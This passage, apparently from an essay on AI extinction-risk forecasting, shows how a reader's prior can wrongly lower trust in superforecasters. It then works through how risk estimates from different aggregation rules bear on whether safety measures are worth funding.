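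A reader's own opinion can enter twice as well. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source loses credibility by reporting something the reader already finds unlikely. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for this model in experiments on how people revise their trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI extinction risk is below 1%, and a 50% chance that the superforecasters are reliable. An unreliable source would call the risk low half the time. When the superforecasters do call it low, the probability that they are reliable becomes:

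(50% × 20%) ÷ ((50% × 20%) + (50% × 50%)) = 28.6%

The reader's trust has dropped from 50% to 28.6% before anyone has checked a forecast. This can be a rational response to a surprising claim. But if the reader then cites that lower trust as independent evidence that the risk is high, they are using their original opinion as evidence for itself. The superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are better evidence about their reliability, because benchmark results don't depend on what the reader thinks about extinction.

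### Acting on the number

Many decisions are the same under every rule. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk and costs one-thousandth of what it would be worth to prevent an otherwise certain extinction. The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is too low to justify it, but every combined estimate in the running example is high enough, even the 1.07% from averaging log-odds. At a tenth of the cost, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the measure would be worthwhile even for someone who trusted only the superforecasters.

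If the measure cost twice as much, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on how much weight the experts get. The measure would be justified if they got 80% but would fall just short if they got 59%. The decision-maker should then spend more effort on whether skill at judging AI capability transfers to judging risk than on the exact correlation between benchmark questions.

The benefit of reducing the risk grows in proportion to the risk, so someone setting a budget can't rely on a threshold. An estimate of 1.93% supports about 14% more spending than the original 1.69%, and an estimate of 6.1% supports 3.6 times as much. If the decision-maker is unsure which rule is right, averaging the resulting probabilities, weighted by confidence in each rule, gives the correct expected benefit. With 60% confidence in the 1.93% from limited transfer, 30% in the 2.48% from full transfer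 and 10% in the 6.1% from correcting both groups, the average is 2.5%. Correcting both groups contributes about a quarter of that average despite its 10% weight, so that correction is worth checking closely before committing a large sum based on it.
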